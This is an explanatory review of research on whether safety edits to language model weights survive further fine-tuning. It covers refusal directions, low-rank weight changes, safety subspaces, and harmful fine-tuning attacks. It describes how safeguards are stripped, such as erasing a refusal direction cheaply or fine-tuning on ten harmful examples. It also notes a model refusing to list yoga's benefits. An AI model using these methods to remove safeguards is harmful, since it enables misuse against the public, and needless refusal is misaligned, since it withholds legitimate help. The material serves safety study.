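# Whether safety edits to a language model's weights can survive further fine-tuning

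## Safety edits, hidden states and later fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that predicts text piece by piece. Nearly everything it can do depends on its weights (also called parameters), which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, a stage called pretraining. They then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous ones, such as a request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A safety edit is any change to the weights meant to make a model refuse such requests or be unable to help with them.

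Training rarely stops there. A hospital, a software firm or a hobbyist may take the finished model and train it further on a smaller dataset of their own, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that the safety edit changed, and ordinary training doesn't protect any of them. The developer has one chance to deal with this problem, before release. Can a safety edit keep working after someone else fine-tunes the model for purposes and by methods the developer doesn't control?

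Developers have other safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. These are useful when a company runs the model on its own servers. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running their own copy can easily switch the filters off. For a model that people can download, the weights are almost the only place left to put a safeguard.

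### Open-weight models in late 2026

Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The best open-weight models now trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares both kinds on a common scale of scores. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored at a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison includes only publicly available models, so the gap between open-weight models and those that laboratories hold privately may be larger.

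Open-weight models trail closed models by a similar margin in hacking ability, where misuse is an immediate worry. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them 4 to 7 months behind closed models, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimated in *The Epoch Brief* that a newer model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind on a different set of tests.

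GLM-5.3 is also an example of how weak built-in safeguards may be. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models. Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

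Most people who want a model without safeguards can download one that someone else has already modified. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the model-sharing site held more than 6,500 models in July whose tags advertised missing safeguards. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, told reporters that its users had produced over 3,500 modified models with 13 million downloads (*Free Software Easily Strips Guardrails From Meta, Google’s Open AI Models*). WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) notes that removing safeguards once took time and deep expertise. It became far easier in 2026. Weidmann regards the safeguards as censorship and says that removing them only makes a model answer. The computer security expert Alan Woodward grants that determined criminals could remove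 the safeguards themselves, but thinks mass distribution is different.

### Refusal and the removal of knowledge

Safety edits have two different aims. Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The model keeps what it learned about dangerous viruses, for example, and the edit affects only when that knowledge appears in its answers. Unlearning is training meant to remove chosen knowledge, so that the model can't provide it even when it complies with a request.

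The two face different tests when someone trains the model again. With refusal, the information a hostile user wants is already in the weights, and the new training only has to stop the model from withholding it. A lasting refusal edit would therefore need to make it hard for training to reach any nearby setting of the weights that releases the information. The changes that end refusal might also destroy the model's ability to answer, or training might find them only slowly.

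Unlearning can be judged by a clearer standard, which is how much training it takes to restore the knowledge. If the knowledge is gone, the model has to be taught the subject again with material that covers it, but a little training may bring back knowledge that was only suppressed. Researchers call this relearning. An unlearned model that learns the subject much faster than a model that never saw the material probably still retains the knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, and they leave open whether later training can remove it in any deep way. The alternative is to keep the material out of pretraining.

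Even a model that truly lacks dangerous knowledge can be given it in the prompt. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a relevant textbook or paper. Unlearning doesn't prevent this, but training the model to refuse could in principle, so a developer might well want both.

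### Who trains the model next

It helps to write the problem down. The developer turns the original weights $\theta_0$ into edited weights $\theta_s$ and releases them. Someone else then picks a procedure $A$ that costs no more than a budget $b$ of data, training steps and computing power, and ends up with the model $A(\theta_s)$. Let $H$ measure how far a model helps with dangerous requests and $U$ how useful it is in general. The safeguard holds at budget $b$ if

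$$H(A(\theta_s)) \le h \quad \text{for every } A \text{ with cost}(A) \le b \text{ and } U(A(\theta_s)) \ge u,$$

where $h$ is the most harm one will tolerate and $u$ is the least usefulness that would make the result worth having.

The developer commits to a safeguard first, and an attacker can then study the released weights, try one procedure after another and keep the best result. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for refusal safeguards, reflects this by giving the attacker full access to weights and hidden states and recording the worst damage over many attacks and settings. It counts tampering as successful when a model complies with more unsafe requests and largely keeps its general capabilities.

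Tampering means changing a model's weights or hidden states in a way that weakens its safeguards, deliberately or not. It includes methods that involve no training, such as deleting some weights or merging two models. Researchers have studied fine-tuning more than any other form of tampering. Fine-tuning occurs in three settings, and the requirements for a safeguard differ greatly between them.

In innocent fine-tuning, someone adapts a model to an ordinary task and accidentally weakens its safeguards. They are not searching for the settings that do the most damage, and they would probably accept precautions that took little effort. A safeguard here only needs to survive training on ordinary data with ordinary settings.

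Safety edits are hardest to preserve when an attacker fine-tunes open weights. The attacker chooses the data and the method, can start over from a clean copy after each failure, and will ignore any precaution that relies on cooperation. The developer can't withdraw the model because other people still have copies.

Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model on the company's own servers. The customer uploads data and can use the resulting model, but never receives the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack that worked on both the open-weight Llama-2 and the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, and concludes that restricting the release of weights does not fix the more basic weakness. The paper is right about the weakness but understates how much more a company can do about it when it runs the training. The company can inspect the data, limit how the weights change, test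 the result before anyone uses it and shut off access later. None of these measures is foolproof, and Casper and colleagues list the detection of disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem. Still, a safeguard that works by altering the training procedure makes sense on a company's servers or with a well-meaning user, but it offers no protection against an attacker who has downloaded the model.

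### Measures and budgets

Researchers usually measure refusal by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing. The rate depends on which requests the testers choose and on who or what judges the answers. An answer may also count as a success even if it would be little use to a criminal.

Many researchers measure unlearning with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, so an unlearned model should score about that both before and after further training. A score of 25% straight after the edit is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the edit may only have suppressed it. Fine-tuning can distinguish the two cases, since the score should rise more quickly if the knowledge was only suppressed.

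Both measures need to be paired with a measure of general ability. A model that produces gibberish gives no dangerous help, so a developer could make any model appear secure by ruining it. An attacker who ruins the model also gains nothing.

The remaining measure is effort, most often the number of training steps until the unwanted behavior returns. A step is one update of the weights, made after the model has processed a batch of examples, so the amount of data in a step depends on the batch size. A thousand steps use 4,000 examples in batches of 4, but 64,000 in batches of 64. Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, gives a better idea of how much data an attack needs, and computing power better reflects its cost. Casper and colleagues write that papers on defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, whereas the best result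 under outside testing is several hundred steps. The outside tests are probably harsher, but several hundred steps can use several thousand examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

No safeguard in the weights can withstand an unlimited budget $b$, because someone with enough data and computing power could overwrite every weight and in effect train a new model. Casper and colleagues say that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. "Robust" therefore always means "robust up to some budget, against the attacks that somebody tried", and a claim of robustness that omits the budget means very little.

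It is less clear how large a fine-tuning budget a safety edit must withstand to be useful. Casper and colleagues observe that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Suitable data could be scarcer than compute, though they consider that unsettled too. The budget that matters is that of the best-equipped person willing to share the result, because once one person has removed the edit and uploaded the model, everyone else can download it.

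### Hidden states and directions

A safety edit might be easy to undo because of what it changes inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a way that is useful for examining such changes.

The model first splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention layers carry information from one token's list to another's, and the layers between them, called MLPs, work on each token separately. If $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding and $f_l$ is what layer $l$ computes, then

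$$h^{(l)} = h^{(l-1)} + f_l,$$

where $f_l$ may draw on the lists of earlier tokens as well. The vector $h^{(l)}$ is the token's hidden state at layer $l$. It is simply the embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. A last step converts the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token.

A hidden state has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The set of all possible hidden states at a layer is called the representation space, or latent space. A direction in this space is a unit vector $v$, and the component of a hidden state $h$ along $v$ is the dot product $h \cdot v$. For example, if a hidden state had only two numbers, $h = (3, 4)$, its component along $(0.6, 0.8)$ would be 5, and its component along the perpendicular direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ would be 0.

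Researchers speak of directions rather than single numbers in the list because, as Elhage and colleagues explain, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The individual coordinates therefore need not mean anything by themselves. The same paper notes that what a layer adds along some set of directions stays there until a later layer removes it. An early layer could thus add a large component along a direction that represents "this request is dangerous", and a much later layer could read that component and make a refusal more likely. Researchers disagree about how many such directions safety training relies on, though much evidence points to a small number.

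### Low-rank changes to the weights

Layers do most of their reading and writing by multiplying with weight matrices. Let $W_0$ be one of these before fine-tuning, and $W_0 + \Delta W$ the same matrix afterwards. The rank of $\Delta W$ is the number of independent directions it acts on. In the simplest case, rank one, the change has the form $\Delta W = b a^\top$, so that for an input $x$

$$\Delta W x = (a \cdot x)\, b.$$

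The change adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the output, in proportion to the input's component along $a$. If that component is zero, the change does not affect the output. A change of rank $r$ does this with $r$ independent pairs of vectors.

Low-rank changes are enough for much fine-tuning. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) froze the original weights and trained only a change of the form $\Delta W = BA$, where $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the matrices they changed had a full rank of up to 12,288, but a change of rank one or two was enough. A square matrix of that size holds about 151 million numbers, while a rank-one change to it needs 24,576. At rank 4, with changes to only some of the matrices, the stored file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes,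 and training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

Their tasks included summarizing conversations and writing database queries, so the result doesn't by itself show that safety edits have low rank. But it does suggest that a low-rank change can shift a model's behavior a lot. Thinking Machines' later *LoRA Primer* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning even at small ranks in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

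*An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation* (2025) points out that adding a low-rank change $\Delta W$ to the original weights $W_0$ may still give a full-rank matrix. The rank of a weight change can also differ from the number of directions in which hidden states move. A rank-one change in an early layer alters the input to every later layer, and because those layers are not linear, the effect can spread over many directions by the last layer.

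If a safety edit adds $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix, then adding $-\Delta W$ cancels it exactly. Because $-\Delta W$ has the same rank as $\Delta W$, LoRA at that rank can represent the reversal of a low-rank edit. This does not show whether fine-tuning would find that reversal or something close to it.

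## How many directions safety training changes

Whether safety edits have low rank is an empirical question. In 2024, four groups of researchers found signs that safety depends on a very small part of a model, but they measured different things. A study can examine how far safety training moves the weights, which weights a finished model needs to refuse, how hidden states shift, or which directions in those hidden states control refusal. Later work has shown that these questions can have very different answers.

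### Small weight changes that steer around a behavior

In the earliest of the four studies, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined toxic language, which is easier to study in a small model than dangerous requests are. They trained GPT2-medium, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 1,024 numbers, with direct preference optimization (DPO). This method uses pairs of continuations and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. After training, the average toxicity score on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic replies fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

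Before this training, Lee and colleagues had found vectors in the MLP layers that make toxic words more likely whenever an input activates them. The training barely changed these vectors or nearly anything else in the model. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. Many tiny changes in the earlier layers had added up to a consistent shift in the hidden states, which now mostly missed the region where the toxic vectors become active. When the researchers altered seven vectors, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

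DPO had therefore bypassed the toxic behavior without removing it. This is good evidence that a small change can have a large effect, but weaker evidence that the change is low rank. The hidden states shifted fairly uniformly, but the weight changes that caused the shift were spread over a large number of vectors in many layers.

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the weight change. They invented an artificial language in which each input combines a task with an object, because a task such as "design" is harmless for a bicycle but dangerous for a bomb. They trained small transformers to carry out the safe combinations and to answer the unsafe ones with a single "null" token. They compared three kinds of safety training (supervised examples, DPO and unlearning) and, where possible, checked the results on Llama-2 7B and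 Llama-3 8B.

Their main finding concerns the null space of a weight matrix. A matrix $W$ can only produce outputs in certain directions. For example,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns two numbers into three, but the third is always zero. The directions that $W$ can never write to form the null space of its transpose, $W^\top$. If training adds a change $\Delta W$ that writes to the third coordinate, later layers receive a signal that the old matrix could not have produced. Jain and colleagues found that safety training wrote largely in such directions in the late MLP layers. The comparison with ordinary instruction training matters here, since these matrices have many more outputs than inputs and most output directions are out of reach anyway. Safety training used the unreachable directions much more than ordinary training did.

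The change also had a large effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. If the change were rank-one, $\Delta W = b a^\top$, the vector $a$ would pick out unsafe inputs and $b$ would point in a direction the old matrix couldn't output. The actual change consisted of several such pairs, but only a few had much effect. After safety training, a single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the spread among the hidden states of unsafe inputs, compared with 12% for safe inputs. The artificial language may exaggerate this, because every unsafe input had the same correct answer.

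Jain and colleagues also scaled up $\Delta W$, the weight change from safety training. This made a weakly trained model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals, while maintaining its performance on safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks produced hidden states much like those of safe inputs, so $\Delta W$ had little effect on them.

### The weights that refusal depends on

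Researchers can also identify which weights a finished model needs in order to refuse, without comparing the model before and after safety training. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this for the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 chat in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They estimated how much each weight mattered for refusals and for ordinary tasks, then picked out the weights that mattered only for refusals. They did the same for ranks, the rank-one pieces that make up a matrix.

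The pieces they isolated made up about 3% of the weights, or 2.5% of the ranks (fewer than 100 out of 4,096). Removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90% in some tests, while the model kept most of its ordinary ability. In one version of the 7B model, average accuracy on six ordinary tasks stayed at 58%, while the model answered 71% of plainly worded harmful requests.

The 3% figure is the share of the model that Wei and colleagues could separate from ordinary ability, not the whole share that safety depends on. The parts that mattered most for refusals also mattered for nearly everything else. Removing the single most important rank cut accuracy from 58% to 38%. Refusals and ordinary ability overlapped more in the attention layers than in the MLP layers.

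Wei and colleagues then tested whether freezing the safety-critical weights would protect a model during later fine-tuning. They trained the 7B model on small numbers of ordinary instruction-following examples. With nothing frozen, ten examples brought the attack success rate to 53% and a hundred brought it to 94%. With the most safety-critical 67% of weights frozen, the figures were 23% and 89%. Freezing reduced the damage from ten examples but did little against a hundred, even though it covered far more than the original 3%. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights. If they are right, the weights a finished model uses to refuse may be a poor guide to which weights a later change has to alter.

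### One direction that controls refusal

The best-known version of the idea concerns hidden states. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models from five families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. In each model they found one direction that affected refusal. Erasing the component of the hidden states along it made the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding to that component made it refuse harmless requests as well. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

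Erasing the direction did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The researchers estimated the computing cost for a model with 70 billion weights at under $5.

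The strength of the effect varied between models. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, three Qwen models complied with 78% to 84%. Three Llama-2 models complied with 61% to 80% without their default instructions, which include safety guidelines, but with only 4% to 23% when those instructions were present. So Llama-2 seems to have had some ability to refuse that did not depend on the direction. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof and say it is unclear what the direction means, since it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

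This experiment also shows what controls refusal, but it doesn't measure how much safety training changed the model. Arditi and colleagues examined only finished chat models, so their result is compatible with safety training that altered one direction or hundreds, as long as refusal depends on a direction that researchers can block.

### Counting directions with singular values

To count the directions that training changed, one needs the same model before and after. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, ran the same prompts through both versions and recorded the hidden states at each layer. Let $h$ be a hidden state before safety training and $h'$ the corresponding one afterwards. They found the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ that best fit

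$$h' \approx W h + b.$$

If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$ and $b$ would be zero. The matrix $W - I$ therefore describes how the shift depends on the starting hidden state, and $b$ is the part of the shift that is the same for all prompts.

The next step is singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces:

$$W - I = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots$$

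The vectors $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the vectors $u_1, u_2, \ldots$. Each piece multiplies a hidden state's component along $v_i$ by the singular value $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, and the number of nonzero singular values is the rank.

With real data hardly any singular value is exactly zero. Researchers therefore pick a threshold $\tau$, such as 95%, and count how many pieces they need to reach that share of the total:

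$$k = \min\left\{ r : \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_r^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \cdots + \sigma_n^2} \ge \tau \right\}.$$

This count is the effective rank. Suppose that hidden states have only three numbers and that four prompts give these results:

| Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
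| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The map that fits them has $b = 0$ and

$$W - I = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 3 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

One piece adds three times the first coordinate to the third, and the other adds the second coordinate to itself. The singular values are 3, 1 and 0, and their squares are 9, 1 and 0, so the larger piece accounts for 90% of the sum of squares. The same change therefore has an effective rank of 1 at a threshold of 90% and 2 at a threshold of 95%.

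Shared shifts can also change the count. If training had also added 10 to the first coordinate of every hidden state, the method of Pan and colleagues would put this into $b$ and still give the same answer. Some researchers instead decompose the list of shifts directly, without fitting a map. The shifts would then be (10, 0, 0), (10, 0, 3), (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 0). Their squared lengths add up to 410, and 400 of that comes from the shared part. A single direction accounts for more than 97% of the total, so the effective rank at 95% drops to 1. Subtracting the average shift first (centering) brings it back to 2.

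### Smaller directions with jobs of their own

Pan and colleagues applied their method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which they had trained further to refuse harmful requests disguised by various jailbreaks. With supervised training, the effective rank was 1 in each of the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and fell back to 1 at the last layer. With DPO, the rank was still rising at the last layer. Pan and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater variety of outputs that DPO encourages. A simpler reason may be that the supervised task, as described in their appendix, was to label each prompt safe or unsafe, and one direction is enough to choose between two labels.

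In the later layers, the largest direction predicted refusal well, and removing it eliminated the refusals the new training had taught. The smaller directions responded to specific features of the jailbreak prompts. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. A third responded to prompts that told the model to begin with "Sure, I'm happy to help". When the researchers removed this direction, the model could no longer refuse one family of jailbreaks but could still refuse others.

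This is a problem for any argument that relies on a low effective rank, because the count leaves out small directions like the one that had this effect. The experiment also measured only what safety training added to a model that could already refuse plain harmful requests. Pan and colleagues expect the rank to rise with larger models and more varied training data.

Several directions can control refusal as a whole, too. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families and found entire cones of refusal directions. Given perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \ldots, b_N$, a cone contains every combination

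$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \cdots + \lambda_N b_N \quad \text{with all } \lambda_i \ge 0 \text{ and at least one } \lambda_i > 0.$$

Two perpendicular vectors define a cone that fills the quarter of the plane between them. Any direction in a refusal cone can suppress refusal when removed and produce it when added. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

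A five-dimensional cone may not contain five separate mechanisms, because removing one direction can change how strongly another appears in later layers, even if the two are perpendicular at one layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, which they call representational independence, that requires an intervention on one direction to leave the other unaffected across the layers. They found several refusal directions that passed this test.

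Removing one direction can stop refusal even when others remain, perhaps because refusal depends on their combined contribution and losing any one brings the total below the level needed. The original finding would then be correct for each model, but the word "single" would be wrong. The direction that Arditi and colleagues found also seems to have included something besides refusal, since removing the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found did 40% less damage to TruthfulQA scores on average.

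*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, of tasks beyond a model's abilities and of unclear instructions. Each category had its own direction, and the safety categories were closer to one another than to the rest. Yet adjusting a model along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing more and wrongly refusing harmless requests. The paper suggests that the categories share a common core, with smaller additions that shape the style of each kind of refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that separated a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

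### Chat formatting and ordinary concepts

*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, May 2026) identified a further problem with counts of this kind. A chat model normally receives each request inside a chat template, a set of markers that show who is speaking. The base model, the version before chat and safety training, normally receives plain text. Comparing the two in the usual way therefore measures the effect of the markers along with the effect of the training.

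Nakamura compared the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 200 harmful requests. Giving both versions the same template reduced the effective rank by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. With this correction, the effective rank at a 95% threshold, averaged over layers, was about 12 for Llama, 17 for Gemma and 16 for Qwen. These models' hidden states have at least 3,584 dimensions, so the correction at first seems to strengthen the case that safety training changes few directions.

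Two further results weaken the case for a low count. The earlier counts used uncentered shifts, so much of what they measured was an average shift that harmless requests largely share. Subtracting that average raised the effective rank to between 76 and 80. Even this may be too low, because 200 prompts can reveal at most 199 directions after centering, and more prompts might reveal more.

Nakamura also applied the uncentered measure to differences unrelated to safety, such as English versus French and questions versus statements. In Llama and Gemma, the measure gave 31 to 37 directions for these differences, 1.9 to 2.7 times the figure for safety. The effect of safety training is therefore only modestly more concentrated than that of an ordinary concept. Low effective rank seems to be common in language models, so finding it for safety isn't evidence of a weakness specific to safety training.

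The largest direction of the shift also differed from the refusal direction defined by Arditi and colleagues. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.18 to 0.39, even with matching templates. After Nakamura subtracted the shift seen on harmless requests, the similarity rose to 0.86 for Gemma, 0.77 for Llama and 0.50 for Qwen. How closely these models match the single-direction account therefore varies by family.

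The number of directions that had to be removed to stop refusal also varied by model. Nakamura removed the directions of the shift in order of size, starting with the largest. Gemma needed only one and Qwen about ten. Llama needed around 20, removed over a wider range of layers, before refusal disappeared completely. Removing the same number of random directions had little effect. In Llama, removing the second-largest direction alone left the refusal rate at 99%, slightly above the untouched model's 97%. The size of a direction is therefore a poor guide to its importance. These results don't contradict Arditi and colleagues, who chose each direction for its effect on refusal, whereas Nakamura ranked directions by how far the hidden states had moved.

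A safety edit with a higher rank is not necessarily sturdier. Nakamura tested this on a toy network with hidden states of 128 numbers, using training that deliberately spread out the change. Two versions had the same effective rank, about 51. After Nakamura removed 40 directions, one version still followed its safety rule every time, while the other followed it 10% of the time.

### The dispute over a separate safety subspace

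A subspace is the set of all combinations of some chosen directions. If safety had a subspace to itself, a developer could protect it and let fine-tuning change everything else. Several protective methods assume something like this. Wei and colleagues seemed to support the assumption when they isolated 3% of the weights as important to safety, but two later studies give reasons to doubt it.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested five Llama and Qwen models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights. They built candidate safety subspaces from the largest singular directions of two weight changes: the difference between a base model and its chat version, and the change from training a base model on safe answers. They then fine-tuned models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and kept only the part of the new weight change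 inside a candidate subspace.

Harmful fine-tuning interacted with these subspaces in the same way as mathematical fine-tuning, which is evidence that the subspaces aren't specific to safety. For both kinds of training, about as much of the update lay inside the candidate subspaces as inside random subspaces of equal rank. But the part inside the candidate subspaces affected behavior more than the part inside the random ones, making mathematical training more useful and harmful training more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a model is sensitive to training of any sort along these directions.

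They also tried the reverse, which is closer to what a defender would do. They fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update inside the candidate subspace. This reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random directions did, but it reduced mathematical ability faster. In a third test, they compared updates from harmful, safety and useful training, and the harmful and safety updates were never the most similar pair. Harmful and harmless prompts also produced hidden states in overlapping regions.

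This is strong evidence against using the largest directions of a safety edit as a filter. It is weaker evidence that no safety subspace exists, because the tests covered only linear subspaces built in particular ways. The smallest candidates contained 1% of the available directions, or 20 for a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, so the tests could easily have missed the effect of a single direction among them that controls refusal. The findings of the two studies are also compatible, because they concern different uses of a subspace. Arditi and colleagues used one to switch off refusal without harming mathematical ability, while Ponkshe and colleagues showed that comparing later fine-tuning with the original safety edit can't separate harmful changes from useful ones.

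Li, Su and colleagues (2026) addressed the dispute in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* by testing whether methods for finding a "safety region" give consistent results across datasets. They applied four methods, which select anything from individual weights to whole layers, to four families of models, using ten safety datasets. A real safety region should be much the same whichever dataset one uses to find it.

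Li and colleagues measured the overlap between two regions by dividing the number of weights in both by the number in at least one. If each region covers 3% of a model's weights and shares half of them with the other, the score is 1.5 divided by 4.5, or one third. The regions had only low to moderate overlap, and it dropped significantly after the researchers refined the regions with harmless requests, a step like the one Wei and colleagues had used to separate safety from ordinary ability.

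Two random regions of 3% would have an overlap score below 2%, so even low scores could mean that the methods detect something real. But a developer needs a region that stays the same for new kinds of harmful requests, and Li and colleagues conclude that current techniques cannot reliably identify one.

### Which version of the claim survives

"Few directions" has meant at least three things in this research, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating them as one.

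| What "few" describes | Evidence for it | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Jain and colleagues: a few directions of the weight change act mainly on unsafe inputs. Wei and colleagues: about 3% of weights matter for refusal but not for other tasks. | Lee and colleagues: tiny changes spread over many layers. Ponkshe and colleagues: the largest directions also serve ordinary learning. Li and colleagues: the chosen region depends on the dataset. |
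| Shifts in hidden states | Pan and colleagues: effective rank of 1 in early layers. Nakamura: 12 to 17 directions. | Nakamura: 76 to 80 after centering, and ordinary concepts are nearly as concentrated. |
| Control over refusal | Arditi and colleagues: one direction is enough in each of 13 models. | Wollschläger and colleagues: several directions can each do this. Nakamura: the largest directions of the shift are not always the ones that matter. |

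The claim about weights has the weakest support. Safety training can change almost every weight slightly, and nobody has found a stable set of weights or a linear subspace that is used only for safety. The claim about hidden states is loosely true, because even 80 directions are a small fraction of several thousand, but it doesn't distinguish safety very well from other things a model represents.

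The best-supported claim is that a few directions control refusal. In the open-weight chat models tested, blocking a few well-chosen directions, often only one, stops most refusals and leaves most ordinary ability intact. Those models have at most 72 billion weights and came out in 2024 or earlier, so the result may not carry over to the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. It also can't be assumed to hold for unlearning, since it concerns only refusal. It doesn't show that fine-tuning undoes a safety edit in the same way, although a mechanism that fails when one direction is blocked should be easy for further training to disable.

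## Why further fine-tuning undoes safety edits

Researchers had seen fine-tuning undo refusals well before they began counting directions, and two groups reported it in October 2023.

### The first findings and a recent confirmation

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then gave the models 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The share of replies given the most harmful rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama-2. The GPT-3.5 job cost less than $0.20, and the Llama-2 job took five training steps.

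Screening the training data for harmful content would not have been enough. Fine-tuning on ten other conversations, written to weaken refusals but free of toxic content, raised the rate of harmful responses to as much as 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% for Llama-2. Every moderation tool the researchers tried failed to flag these conversations. Even Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Refusals weakened more for some topics, such as malware and fraud, than for most others.

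Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight models from five organizations, using 100 harmful examples and one hour of computing on a single graphics processor. Before this, the models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 test questions. Afterward, they did so for at least 98%. Their average scores on six tests of general ability barely changed.

The test questions came from three categories of harm that were absent from the fine-tuning examples. The examples were also all in English, yet the fine-tuned 13B version of Llama-2 gave forbidden answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. A hundred English examples can't teach a model a new subject in French, so the models must already have been able to answer, and fine-tuning only stopped them from refusing.

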